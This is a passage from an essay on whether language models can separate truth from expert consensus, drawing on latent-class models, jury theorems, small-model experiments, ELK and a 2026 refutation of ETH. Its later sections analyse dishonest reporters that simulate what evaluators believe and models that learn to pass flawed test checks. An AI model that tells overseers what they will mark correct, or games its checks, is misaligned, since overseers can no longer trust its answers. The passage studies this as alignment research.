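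However, a model's parameters may not be identifiable even when there are more free numbers than unknowns. A model with three classes and four yes-or-no reporters, for example, has 15 free numbers and 14 unknowns, but its parameters are not identifiable. Instead of relying on counting, Allman and colleagues used J. Kruskal's theorem about three-way tables. With two classes and three reporters, the theorem's condition holds when each reporter asserts true and false statements at different rates, because a reporter who asserts both equally often gives no information about which are true.

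The result is "generic", meaning that it can fail for some parameter values, but values drawn at random would almost never be among them. It also assumes that we know exactly how often each pattern of reports occurs, which no finite body of text provides, and that we know the number of classes. If writers differ by political party as well as by knowledge, statements may fall into four classes (true or false, congenial to one party or the other), and the bound that Allman and colleagues proved then requires five reporters. Someone who fitted only two classes to such text might find the split between the parties and mistake it for the split between true and false.

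### Which class is the true one

The equation m₁² = 0.64 has a second solution, m₁ = −0.8. In that solution the three writers are right 10%, 30% and 30% of the time, every statement has the opposite truth value, and the reports are the same. Statisticians call this label swapping. It is rarely a problem for them, because someone sorting bacteria into two species doesn't care which species comes first, but here we want to know which statements are the true ones. The arithmetic agents in the persona experiments had the same symmetry.

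Ruling out the swap requires an added assumption. The usual one is that writers are right more often than wrong, which is safe for the locations of cities but much less safe for nutrition. A few statements whose truth is already known would also work, provided that each writer's error rates are the same across all statements. If a writer is good on geography and bad on nutrition, each subject needs its own known statements to determine which label means true.

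Anthropologists use a closely related model for a different purpose. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, wanted to interview members of a community without knowing the answers to their own questions. Each informant has a competence D, the probability of knowing an answer, and guesses otherwise. With L answers to choose from, the informant is right with probability

D + (1 − D)/L

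An informant with a competence of 0.7 should get 76% of the answers right on a five-option questionnaire. The model rules out the swapped solution by assuming that competence is never negative. Informants who agree more with the rest receive higher competence scores, and their answers then count for more. On familiar topics, four informants were enough for good results.

This procedure recovers a culture's answer key. Romney and colleagues call one of their assumptions "common truth", but it requires only that all the informants share a culture, whatever that culture believes. They applied the same equations to a general-knowledge test, where the answers were facts they could look up, and to how people in Guatemala classify diseases, where the answers were local beliefs. The hidden class in a latent-class model is whatever makes the reports agree, which need not be the truth.

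### One expert against three amateurs

When the assumptions hold, a reader can rationally disagree with the best writer. Suppose that a model has learned how accurate four writers are and initially gives a statement p a 50% chance of being true. The best writer, who is right 90% of the time, denies p, while the other three, who are each right 70% of the time, assert it.

The expert would deny p with probability 0.1 if it were true and 0.9 if it were false, so the denial multiplies the odds by 1/9. Each assertion multiplies them by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. If the four writers err independently, the odds on p are

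(1/9) × (7/3)³ ≈ 1.41

Given the testimony alone, T(p) is therefore about 59%, while S(p) is close to zero because the most reliable writer has denied p.

It took fairly special numbers to do so. If the expert were right 93% of the time, T(p) would fall to 49%. Against two independent experts of the original quality, it would take six amateurs to bring the odds above even. And if the three amateurs all copied one text, they count as one witness:

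(1/9) × (7/3) ≈ 0.26

T(p) is then about 21%, and the reader should side with the expert after all.

The three copyists agree with each other on every statement, and each agrees with the expert on 66%. A reader who doesn't notice the copying would calculate m values from these rates and conclude that the copyists are infallible and the expert is right only 66% of the time, which is a worse mistake than miscounting. These values fit the data perfectly, so no statistic of the assertions and denials could reveal the error. The procedure has correctly recovered a hidden class, but that class is what the copied text says rather than what is true.

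Language models are trained on the wording of assertions as well as their content, and identical sentences are a good sign of copying. But when writers learn the same thing from the same textbook and put it in their own words, there is no such sign.

### When everyone relies on the same belief

The copyists are a small instance of a general limit. Let X be the truth of a statement and C be what a community of writers collectively believes about it. X influences C through whatever research the community has done, and C influences what each writer reports. Suppose that the writers have no other access to X. Their reports r₁, …, rₙ are then independent given C, and the probability of any pattern of reports is

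P(r₁, …, rₙ) = Σ P(C = c) × P(r₁ | c) × … × P(rₙ | c)

where the sum runs over the two possible beliefs, c = 1 (the statement is true) and c = 0 (it is false). This is the latent-class model again with C in the place of truth, and X doesn't appear in it. Given at least three writers and an assumption to fix the labels, a reader can recover how often the community believes statements and how faithfully each writer repeats the common view. With enough reports on one statement, the reader can also recover what the community believes about it. More writers make all this more precise, but they add nothing about X.

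The text places only one constraint on the truth. Let u be the probability that the community believes a true statement and v the probability that it believes a false one. Then

P(C = 1) = π u + (1 − π) v

The reader knows the left side of the equation, but the right side has three unknowns. If the community believes 60% of all statements, the following worlds would all produce the same text. The numbers are invented.

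| Statements that are true | True statements believed | False statements believed | Believed statements that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

In the top row the community is infallible, and in the bottom row its beliefs have nothing to do with the facts.

If the most reliable writer asserts what the community believes, the last column is a in the formula T(p) = a × S(p) + b × (1 − S(p)). A model cannot learn a or b from text of this kind, so they must come from somewhere else, such as a built-in tendency to treat text as reliable. As long as a is larger than b, T ranks all statements in the same order as S, so a probe that separates high values from low ones would work equally well for both.

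*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) proves a version of this limit for courtrooms. It responds to Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a large enough majority is almost certain to be right if jurors err independently and each is right more than half the time. But jurors all see the same evidence, so their errors are not independent. If the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, it can mislead all of them at once. Even an observer who knows the defendant is guilty should, after watching ten jurors vote to acquit, expect the eleventh to acquit too.

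In their model, jurors vote independently given the evidence, and each is more likely than not to read it as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, the chance that the majority matches that ideal reading approaches 100%, but the chance that the verdict is correct rises only to the chance that the evidence is not misleading. Suppose the prior odds of guilt are even and the evidence points the wrong way 10% of the time, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Even a unanimous guilty vote from ten million jurors then leaves a 10% chance of innocence. *Jury theorems*, a later assessment of this literature, says it is incorrect in almost all real applications to consider huge groups infallible.

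Each new textbook that gave the number of human chromosomes as 48 was further evidence that biologists believed this, but it was hardly any evidence of the true number unless its author had counted chromosomes independently.

### Other routes from the world to the page

The derivation assumes that writers learn about X only through C, but plenty of writing breaks that assumption. Laboratories publish tables of raw measurements, newspapers print a forecast on Monday and the actual weather on Tuesday, and journals retract papers. All of these can contain information about the truth that did not come through the common belief.

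However many writers repeat the common belief, they count together as one reporter on X. The identifiability result requires three, so a reader needs two more sources that depend on X directly and whose errors are independent of C and of each other. The truth is then identifiable, again up to a swap of labels. If the reader already knows how often an instrument errs, that instrument and the common belief are enough, because there are then three unknowns and three free numbers to determine them.

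T can then differ from S on a particular claim. Suppose the reader has learned that claims of a certain kind are true nine times out of ten when specialists agree on them, and a measurement that is right 95% of the time contradicts one of these claims. The odds that the claim is true fall from 9 to 9/19, so T is about 32%. S stays near 1 until the specialists notice the measurement. This calculation holds only if the measurement's errors are independent of what the specialists believe. If experimenters discard readings that disagree with the textbook, the published tables also depend on C and lose most of their value as evidence.

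Later corrections are of more limited use. Retractions and histories of science can teach a model how often expert opinion of a given kind turns out wrong, which it can't learn from text that reflects a single shared belief. But that lowers T equally for every current claim of that kind, without singling out the mistaken ones. Once specialists have accepted a correction, S moves along with T. To disagree with living specialists about one claim, a model needs evidence about that claim that they have overlooked. Old texts may sometimes provide such evidence by implying a discovery that none of their authors made.

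### What people say others believe

People also write about what other people think, which a count of assertions ignores. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) found a way to use this information. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, presumably because it is a large and famous city in that state. The minority who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg.

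Weighting the votes by confidence did not help, because both groups were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues proved that even with infinitely many perfectly rational respondents, the votes and confidence levels can be consistent with either answer being correct. In their example, two thirds of respondents answer yes to each of two questions with a confidence of 2/3, and the rest answer no with a confidence of 5/6. The correct answer is no to one question and yes to the other.

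So they also asked each respondent to predict how others would vote, and chose what they call the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that got more votes than people had predicted. For example, 60% of people might say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital and 90% if it were. Respondents who know these two figures, but not which case is true, will predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. Philadelphia is not the capital, so the actual vote is 60% yes, and "no" gets more votes than predicted.

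The same comparison resolves the pair of questions with identical votes and confidence levels. For each question, the respondents are ideal reasoners who share background knowledge about how likely each answer is and how people would vote if it were correct. Because that knowledge differs between the questions, they predict on average that 81% will say yes to the first and 42% to the second. The actual figure is 67% both times, so the method picks no for the first and yes for the second.

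Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items, including state capitals, trivia, photographs of skin lesions for dermatologists to diagnose, and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The improvement was 48% on the state capitals but only 14% on the trivia, where people mostly predicted a nearly even split of answers, so their predictions gave the method little information.

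The surprisingly popular method can do more than find the few people who know the answer, as the art prices show. Most works of art are cheap, so a sensible person who sees an unfamiliar piece guesses low. A typical professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the professional panel would recognise this only 10% of the time. Voting counts the shared assumption that art is cheap once for every voter, while the surprisingly popular method discounts it because everyone expects the others to guess low.

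Writers often reveal what they think other people believe, which is information this method needs. A writer who knows that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania may well add that many people think it is Philadelphia, while a writer who thinks it is Philadelphia has no reason to mention Harrisburg. A language model could in principle learn to use this asymmetry. Phrases such as "contrary to popular belief" are not enough, since a person who thinks the moon landing was a hoax also expects to be in the minority. The method also needs the share of people who actually hold each belief, and how often a claim appears in text may be a poor guide to that.

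The method helps separate truth from popular opinion but does much less to separate T from S. The proof assumes that people's private evidence is independent once the correct answer is fixed. If all of that evidence comes through a shared belief, the method recovers that belief. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that when the available evidence is misleading, the answer that fits it best may be wrong. In 1940, for example, the surprisingly popular answer among biologists would very likely have been that humans have 48 chromosomes.

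### Small models trained on contradictory mathematics

All of these results concern what an ideal reader could infer. They don't show whether training on next-token prediction makes a network favour correct answers. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training transformers from scratch on mathematical problems with contradictory solutions.

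The main corpus contains 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each appears twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In the random condition, every incorrect solution contains its own arbitrary error. In the coherent condition, all incorrect solutions to problems of one type follow the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c. These are coherent errors in the strict sense, because anyone who applies the rule gets the same wrong answer.

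Researchers usually measure a model's preference by comparing the probability of the correct solution with that of one incorrect solution. Krestnikov shows that this comparison is biased. Suppose an error can take ten forms and a model simply reproduces the frequencies in its training text. It gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one 5%, so the correct solution wins every comparison even though the model has no preference. Krestnikov therefore adds up all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have produced:

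share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong solution))

A model that reproduces the frequencies has a share of exactly 50%, however many forms the errors take.

The share against random errors was 59.0% for a model with 86 million parameters, and 59.4% on a second corpus built differently. The usual comparison on the first corpus favoured the correct solution 87.4% of the time, which overstates the excess above chance about fourfold. Models with 3.5 to 26 million parameters showed no preference on the first corpus, although the measure penalises small models because they assign some probability to wrong solutions that never occurred in training. On the second corpus, a model with 12 million parameters already showed the preference.

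Against the coherent rules, there was no preference at any size. The shares ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%, and they fell below 50% mainly because the false solutions were slightly shorter and shorter strings tend to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%. When Krestnikov made the coherent errors more common than correct solutions in the second corpus, the smallest model followed the numbers. With 60% of solutions wrong, it preferred the false answer in 72% of comparisons, and with 80% wrong, in 90%. (The usual comparison is fair here, because a coherent rule produces only one wrong answer per problem.)

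Krestnikov first explained the preference by compression. A set of random errors takes more information to describe than a correct rule does, so a network under pressure to store its training text compactly should favour the rule. Two experiments seemed to support this explanation, but neither did when Krestnikov reanalysed them with the share measure. In one, the corpus contained several false rules, and one was chosen at random for each problem. Going from one false rule to two raised the model's accuracy in the usual comparison from 47% to 79%, but the share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. In the other, a single false rule was given more and more arbitrary constants, and the share did not rise as they were added. Krestnikov withdrew the explanation and now treats compression as a motivation for the work rather than a measured cause.

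Whether the model can learn which wrong answer will appear is a better predictor of the outcome. In another experiment, each problem had about 17 possible wrong answers, and Krestnikov varied how the ones in the corpus were chosen. The shares for a model with 474 million parameters were as follows.

| How the corpus chooses the wrong answer | Share of the correct solution |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
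| By a fixed rule too complex for the model to learn | 54.8% |
| By three digits of the problem | 48.8% |
| By two digits of the problem | 49.2% |
| By one digit of the problem | 43.4% |

The contrast between a random choice and a choice by one digit persisted in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters, but this doesn't show that they came to prefer the false system. At 474 million parameters, the correct solution still had a 65.1% share against the one wrong answer that the corpus would use. The low overall share may mean only that these models were less sure of the arithmetic, and Krestnikov could not tell which explanation was right.

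The finding on coherent rules had one exception. Models favored the correct solution over a rule that added the same constant to the first product in each calculation and left the remaining steps correct. The correct share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Coherence alone therefore does not determine which false rules survive training, and Krestnikov has no explanation for the exception.

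Both main results fit the reporter model. Random errors are inconsistent with each other, so the correct rule is the only one in the corpus that connects problems to answers. If the errors instead follow a coherent rule, the corpus contains two equally common rules, and nothing in the text shows which is true.

But the experiments measure what the models predict, not what they represent. A perfect predictor of the main corpus would have a share of 50% in both conditions, because half of the solutions are wrong. The extra nine points against random errors therefore reflect imperfect prediction, and the training objective doesn't reward them. A model with a share of 50% might still have an internal variable that separates the two systems. The arithmetic networks in the persona experiments computed both the truthful and the untruthful answer before choosing one.

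### From small corpora to large models

Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, and the specific percentages probably don't carry over to them. The corpora cover a narrow range of mathematics, with errors as common as correct answers in most conditions. The architecture may also matter. An older design with 413 million parameters had a share of only 51.2% against random errors, while a newer design of almost the same size had 56.8%.

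The bigger difference is that a small corpus may contain nothing that conflicts with a false rule. If a(b + c) equalled ab + c, shop receipts would not add up, floor plans would give the wrong areas and computer programs would fail their tests. A large model is trained on text about all of these, and each provides separate evidence of the correct rule. Krestnikov found some evidence that such checks help. When the problems with coherent errors also included steps that verified results using another kind of mathematics, the smallest model preferred the correct solution in 70.9% of comparisons, up from 47.2%. At 86 million parameters, the figure rose from 51.4% to 60.5%. These results are only suggestive because they come from the usual comparison, and Krestnikov did not compute the share for this experiment.

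A false belief can also be consistent with everything else a model reads. Krestnikov trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs, half of them altered by a fixed substitution that turned every "France" into "Japan" and every "Paris" into "Tokyo". The models preferred the original paragraph in only 45.9% to 48.7% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference. The substitution kept the altered paragraphs consistent with each other, so the false account had as much support as the true one.

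The limit on shared belief comes from what the text contains, so it doesn't depend on the size of the model. How much it matters depends on how many other things a claim affects. An error in arithmetic soon conflicts with other claims, and a large model's training text has a fair chance of including the conflict. But the date of a minor battle that every historian takes from the same chronicle may affect nothing else that anyone wrote down. If the chronicler got it wrong, even all the histories ever written would give a model no evidence of the error.

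## What training on judged or checked answers can settle

After pre-training, developers usually ask a model questions and reward the answers that an evaluator marks right. This can add information that ordinary text lacks. If people do the marking, the reward favours whatever they believe, so it may not help separate truth from the best-informed writer's opinion. Some programs can also mark answers, and their results can contradict what every expert believes.

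### The diamond and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. Its predictor takes camera footage and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for plans whose predicted footage looks good to the owners. Under some of those plans, a thief might put a fake screen in front of the camera and leave with the diamond. The predictor could hardly forecast that footage correctly without taking the screen into account, so the information the owners want is somewhere inside it.

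To get the information out, the developers add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal variables and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator finds the variables that stand for the diamond's position and puts them into ordinary words. A human simulator uses only the planned actions and the predicted footage to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

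If people label every training case correctly, both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss, however many cases there are. They differ only in cases like the fake screen, where the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. If people mislabel some training cases, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes.

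The direct translator outputs T, the system's own estimate, while the human simulator outputs the opinion of whoever supplied the labels. A person watching a screen is not the best-informed writer, but the simulator's answers follow S if leading specialists supply the labels.

### Two penalties that might favour the translator

Since correct labels cannot distinguish the reporters, Christiano and colleagues looked for other differences that training could penalise, such as complexity. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason about the whole scene, while a direct translator needs only something like a dictionary from the predictor's variables to human concepts. If the dictionary is simpler than the model of human reasoning, penalising complexity favours the translator.

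But the dictionary grows as the predictor's concepts become less like ours, while the size of the simulator depends only on how people think. If the predictor represents the room as a cloud of atoms, the rule for counting the people in it might be longer than the entire model of human reasoning. Christiano and colleagues concede that this example is not very realistic, but they say existing networks already look complicated enough inside to make translation difficult.

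They also considered the order in which the predictor computes things. The human simulator needs the predicted footage, which the predictor computes last. The direct translator can start earlier, as soon as the predictor has computed what happens to the diamond. To favor the direct translator, developers could penalize the reporter for its own computation plus all the computation needed to produce the variables it reads.

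Their counterexample is a careful thief who rigs the camera to always show the diamond, then steals it only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, the owners will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but the theft may or may not go ahead. Suppose a reporter answers "safe" as soon as it can establish that either the diamond is safe or the owners will think so. It can stop once the camera is rigged, before a direct translator could, so it receives a smaller penalty even though its answer is worse.

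Something similar can happen with T and S. A model can recall from its training text what specialists think of a hard conjecture, but finding out whether the conjecture is true may take a long proof. A penalty on computation would then favour the Source variable.

In early 2022, the three researchers' organisation, the Alignment Research Center, offered prizes for better ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* sorts about 90% of them into families and gives counterexamples. For instance, one idea is to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state even when the footage is the same, because a human simulator's answers would not. A dishonest reporter can satisfy this by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the footage.

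We shouldn't conclude too much from this record of failure. Christiano and colleagues were looking for a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected any proposal that could possibly fail. They did not estimate how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

### When honest answers are true answers

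*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) restates the problem mathematically using causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, circles stand for facts about the world, squares for decisions and diamonds for rewards. An arrow means one thing influences another, and an arrow into a square means the decision-maker can see the fact at its other end.

Friedl and colleagues' main example is a system that answers questions about the weather from a station's reports. In their diagram, arrows run from the measured temperature, rainfall and wind speed to the system's answer. Sunshine influences the measurements, but the station does not record it and the developers cannot see it, so they cannot check answers about it and reward the correct ones. The diagram therefore has no arrow from sunshine to the reward. Friedl and colleagues call such a fact latent.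 The system may still be able to infer it from the temperature and the rainfall.

One diagram represents the world as it is, and another represents the system's beliefs about it. A truthful answer matches the world, while an honest answer is the one that the belief diagram makes most probable. For a yes-or-no question, the honest answer is "yes" when T, the probability that the belief diagram gives to "yes", is above one half, and "no" when T is below it.

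Friedl and colleagues use football referees to illustrate that an honest person can still be wrong, either from lacking information or from having a bad model of the world. A referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time will occasionally repeat one of their errors, because nothing in view shows that they are wrong. Another referee has perfect linesmen but believes that they have taken bribes, and so overrules a correct call.

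According to Theorem 4.1, honest and truthful answers coincide if the system's observations determine the correct answer and the system is sufficiently capable. A sufficiently capable system earns close to the maximum reward under every change to the world that the diagram allows. An earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt implies that such a system has a nearly accurate model of causes and effects. The true diagram gives the correct answer a probability of 1, so once the system's errors are small enough, its own diagram gives that answer a probability above one half.

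The requirement about information is hard to meet. Even the most capable person could not have met it for the number of human chromosomes with only the textbooks of 1940.

### Feedback with mistakes and feedback without

Developers cannot see a system's beliefs, so they cannot reward honesty directly, but they can reward answers that an evaluator marks as true. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to label code as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's verdicts. The developers hope that it will also catch flaws too subtle for the engineer to spot.

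Suppose the engineer always overlooks one kind of bug. Shown a program with that bug, the model might put the probability that the program is correct at 5% and the probability that the engineer will call it correct at 95% (the figures are invented). The answer "correct" then earns the reward 95% of the time, compared with 5% for the honest answer.

Theorem 5.1 generalises this. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every system that maximises the reward is dishonest and acts as an evaluation simulator, which gives the answers the evaluator would judge true. A mistake is learnable if the system's best prediction of the truth differs from its best prediction of the verdict. If the engineer instead slipped at random on one program in ten, the most likely verdict on a program with a bug would still be "incorrect", so an honest system would earn the most reward.

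Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. On the training questions, the same answers maximise a reward for giving the most probable true answer and a reward for matching the evaluator. A system that aims to match the evaluator everywhere therefore has a perfect training record, and training may produce it if every system with such a record is a possible result. That system would go wrong only on bugs that the engineer would miss.

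### How much depends on indifference

Friedl and colleagues call the condition in that last step indifference. A training strategy is indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. Assuming this for all equally capable systems means assuming most of the conclusion, since the simulator is one of those systems. The theorem's main contribution is to prove that perfect feedback does not rule out the simulator.

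The theorem shows that training may produce a simulator, but it is compatible with this happening every time or once in a million runs. In practice, the usual training procedure reaches some of the systems that fit the data much more easily than others. For example, the small models trained on contradictory mathematics favoured correct solutions over random errors by more than their training objective rewarded. Such biases might favour honest systems or simulators, and the theorem doesn't show which. It rules out a guarantee based only on how a system behaves during training, so developers who understood those biases, or who could inspect the system's internal variables, might still be able to justify more confidence.

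All three theorems also assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so they don't address the translation problem that made the complexity penalty fail. Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 apply to "almost all" diagrams in which the system makes a single decision, its best choice depends on the facts, and its answer affects only its reward. This excludes forecasts that change the events they predict. Friedl and colleagues also assume that every system draws all the conclusions its model of the world supports, which no real system does.

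These theorems constrain what a system answers without settling what it represents. The proof of Theorem 5.1 even requires the simulator to have the right belief. Friedl and colleagues can call the simulator's answer dishonest only because its own model of the world favours a different one. If the simulator represented only the engineer's opinion, the same answer would be an honest mistake.

A model that repeats writers' errors may therefore still have a Truth variable, much as the arithmetic networks computed an answer that the current agent would not give. But the theorem is about ideally capable systems, and a real model trained on flawed labels may have no such variable. The unsupervised methods in the next section are meant to find one without using labels.

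### Checks that bypass opinion

The evaluator in these theorems need not be a person. Developers can check a model's prediction of what a program will print by running the program. The proof checker Lean accepts a proof of a formal statement only if every step follows from the axioms and the steps before it. Later events show whether a forecast was right.

Specialists may answer "yes" to a question when the truth is "no" and the model's evidence points to "no". Training will then reward "yes" if specialists mark the answers, but "no" if a sound check is used. Such a question is a labelled case in which T and S disagree.

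However, the incentive may be weak. Suppose specialists are wrong on 2% of the checked questions and the model has enough evidence to recognise half of those errors. Answering by S earns the reward 98% of the time, and answering by T earns it 99% of the time if the model never wrongly overrules the specialists. If the training questions are school exercises with well-known answers, the difference is zero. The strength of the incentive therefore depends less on the number of checked answers than on how many of them would have surprised an expert.

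For forecasts, developers can use a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster expects the best score by reporting its actual probability. One such rule charges (q − x)², where q is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the model's own probability is T, its expected charge for reporting q is

T(1 − T) + (q − T)²

The expected penalty is smallest when q equals T. If T is 0.32 and the specialists' figure is 0.9, repeating their figure adds about 0.34 to the expected penalty. But Friedl and colleagues point out that such rules work on a forecaster who already wants a good score. Developers need a model that stays honest when its answers aren't being scored.

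Experts' forecasts sometimes fail, and the record of their failures is useful training data. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow revisits a 2022 article in which he wrote that AI was a long way from filling in the details of the informal proofs in one of his papers. He did not imagine that AI would find the proofs themselves in less than five years.

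### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in October 2026 shows how T and S can agree for decades and then differ without any new observation of the world. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n switches and a list of rules, each naming three switches and a position for each. A setting of the switches satisfies a rule if at least one of the three is in its named position, and the task is to decide whether any setting satisfies every rule. Trying all the settings takes about 2ⁿ steps. ETH, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is the claim that for some fixed c greater than zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

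Specialists expected the hypothesis to survive, but they were not certain. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow discussed several strong assumptions, including SETH, a stronger version of ETH. He wrote that nobody could be completely confident in them, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future. In *NP is Hard* (2018), he argued that the field's major surprises had all come early, with none on that scale since the early 1990s.

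The same post gives probabilities for P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Ryan Williams, another leading theorist, gave a 20% chance that the conjecture is false, which Fortnow considered nearly 20 points too high. ETH implies P ≠ NP, so nobody can consistently consider ETH more probable. Williams could therefore have given ETH at most 80% at the time, while Fortnow's view allowed a figure close to 100%.

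It seems that the best-informed writer, a leading specialist, would have called ETH probably true. Many careful papers state results in the form "if ETH holds, then..." without asserting ETH, but specialists in this field do take sides without a proof. In *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, Barak (2012) argued that it is possible to be too sceptical, and tended to agree with Scott Aaronson that physicists or chemists with comparable evidence would already have declared P ≠ NP a law of nature. A model that had read everything such specialists wrote, but had done no mathematics of its own, would have had no good reason to disagree.

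OpenAI announced its model's refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic released a separate paper soon afterwards. 新智元's *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic credits Claude with finding the core algorithm without human intervention. It also quotes OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck calling the result the biggest surprise in 20 years.

Fortnow describes OpenAI's algorithm in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, its running time is 2 raised to a constant multiple of

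n × (log log n) / √(log n)

Under ETH, the exponent has to stay above c × n for some fixed c. Here the multiplier of n shrinks towards zero, so it eventually falls below any fixed c. But it shrinks very slowly. If we leave out the constant and use base-2 logarithms, it is 1 when n is 2¹⁶ and still 0.5 when n is 2²⁵⁶.

Testing the algorithm on actual puzzles could never have shown that ETH was false. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better of the two versions in OpenAI's paper just tries every setting of the variables unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer's memory could hold. The result was successfully checked with a proof in Lean instead.

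The table follows the statement "ETH is true" through these events. The probabilities are invented.

| Stage | T | S |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model looks for a refutation | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The model has a checked proof that ETH is false, and no specialist has seen it | near 0 | 0.75 |
| Specialists accept the refutation | near 0 | near 0 |

Nothing outside the model has to change between the first two rows. The axioms and definitions in the proof were available in 1999, and the model added computation. Friedl and colleagues assume ideal reasoners who draw every consequence of their axioms, and such a reasoner would have given ETH a probability of zero from the start. For a real model, the evidence behind T has to include the calculations the model has completed, because otherwise T could never be 0.75 for a statement that mathematics alone refutes.

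It is also unclear what a probability of 0.75 means for such a statement. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, suggests that it refers less to whether the statement is true than to how likely it is that there is a reason for it to be true. Mathematicians can link the two by assuming that a surprising and natural statement is not true by coincidence. On this account, a Truth variable for an open conjecture would track the chance of finding such a reason, and would change sharply if a long search found one.

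T and S differed only briefly, at least in public. On 28 October, two days after the announcement, Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity that he had not verified the proof but that it was safe to assume ETH was false. Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi to help examine the result. According to 许, OpenAI did not pay the group or ask its members to sign confidentiality agreements, and the group plans to hold an online review meeting before the end of 2026 and to meet in person in 2027. Testing for T and S on this statement would have required access to the model's activations before the announcement.

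Old text about ETH can still help with an easier test, which is to distinguish T and S from a variable that tracks what most texts support. 新智元 counts hundreds of papers that assume the hypothesis, and these will remain in training collections alongside far fewer that report its refutation. In a model that has learned of the refutation, T and S should both be low for "ETH is true", while the variable that tracks what most texts support might stay high.

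Refuting ETH does not refute everything that people derived from it. Fortnow notes that OpenAI's algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour of a list of cities. Claims that such problems are hard have lost some of their support, but they may well be true. T should fall for each claim that rested on ETH, by an amount that depends on the claim's other support. A well-informed writer would make the same adjustment.

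### What the checker will accept

Training on checked answers rewards a model for passing a check instead of for matching what a writer would say. The model could therefore learn a variable that represents whether the checker will accept an answer. This is the evaluation simulator again, with a machine as the evaluator. How far the variable departs from truth depends on the kind of check.

Tests of computer code can accept wrong answers. Suppose a program should sort any list of numbers, and the developers try it on 50 lists, none of which repeats a number. A program that deletes repeated numbers will pass. If the tests always have this gap, it is a learnable mistake in the sense of Theorem 5.1, and a model that predicts the test result will get more reward than one that judges whether the program is correct. Forecasts have a related weakness, because the people who decide whether a forecast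 came true usually rely on a named source, such as an official statistic or a newspaper report, so the outcome they record can still reflect a writer's opinion.

A proof that Lean accepts establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to judge whether that statement expresses the claim people care about. Szeider checked this for ETH and found that the Lean version correctly states the intended result, though with a weaker bound on the running time than the paper's main theorem gives. Either bound refutes the hypothesis, but Lean checked only the weaker one.

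More often, a proof checker rejects a proof of something true, or never receives one. Fortnow gives an example in *Complexity and Lean* (2026). A well-known proof in his field needs the fact that a computer can quickly combine strings of bits with a few basic operations. He had left this out of an earlier write-up because it seemed so obvious, yet it is very complicated to prove in Lean. The same proof requires n^k × 2^(−n) to be less than 1. When k is 2, this fails for n = 2, 3 and 4, so a formal proof must treat short inputs separately, while a writer on paper skips them. For a model that has not worked out the missing details, T and S would both be high for the theorem, but the probability that the checker accepts its proof would be low.

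The checker gives no verdict on some questions. In *Open No More* (2026), Fortnow describes OpenAI's earlier release of 722 manuscripts that solve 372 major open problems, some with Lean proofs. The AI had solved under 10% of the problems it received. A system that rewards only accepted proofs would have rewarded neither an attempted proof nor an attempted disproof of the rest. P versus NP is also still open, and in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) Fortnow advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. T for "P = NP" and T for "P ≠ NP" must add up to 1, but the probability that a checker will accept a proof can be close to zero for both.

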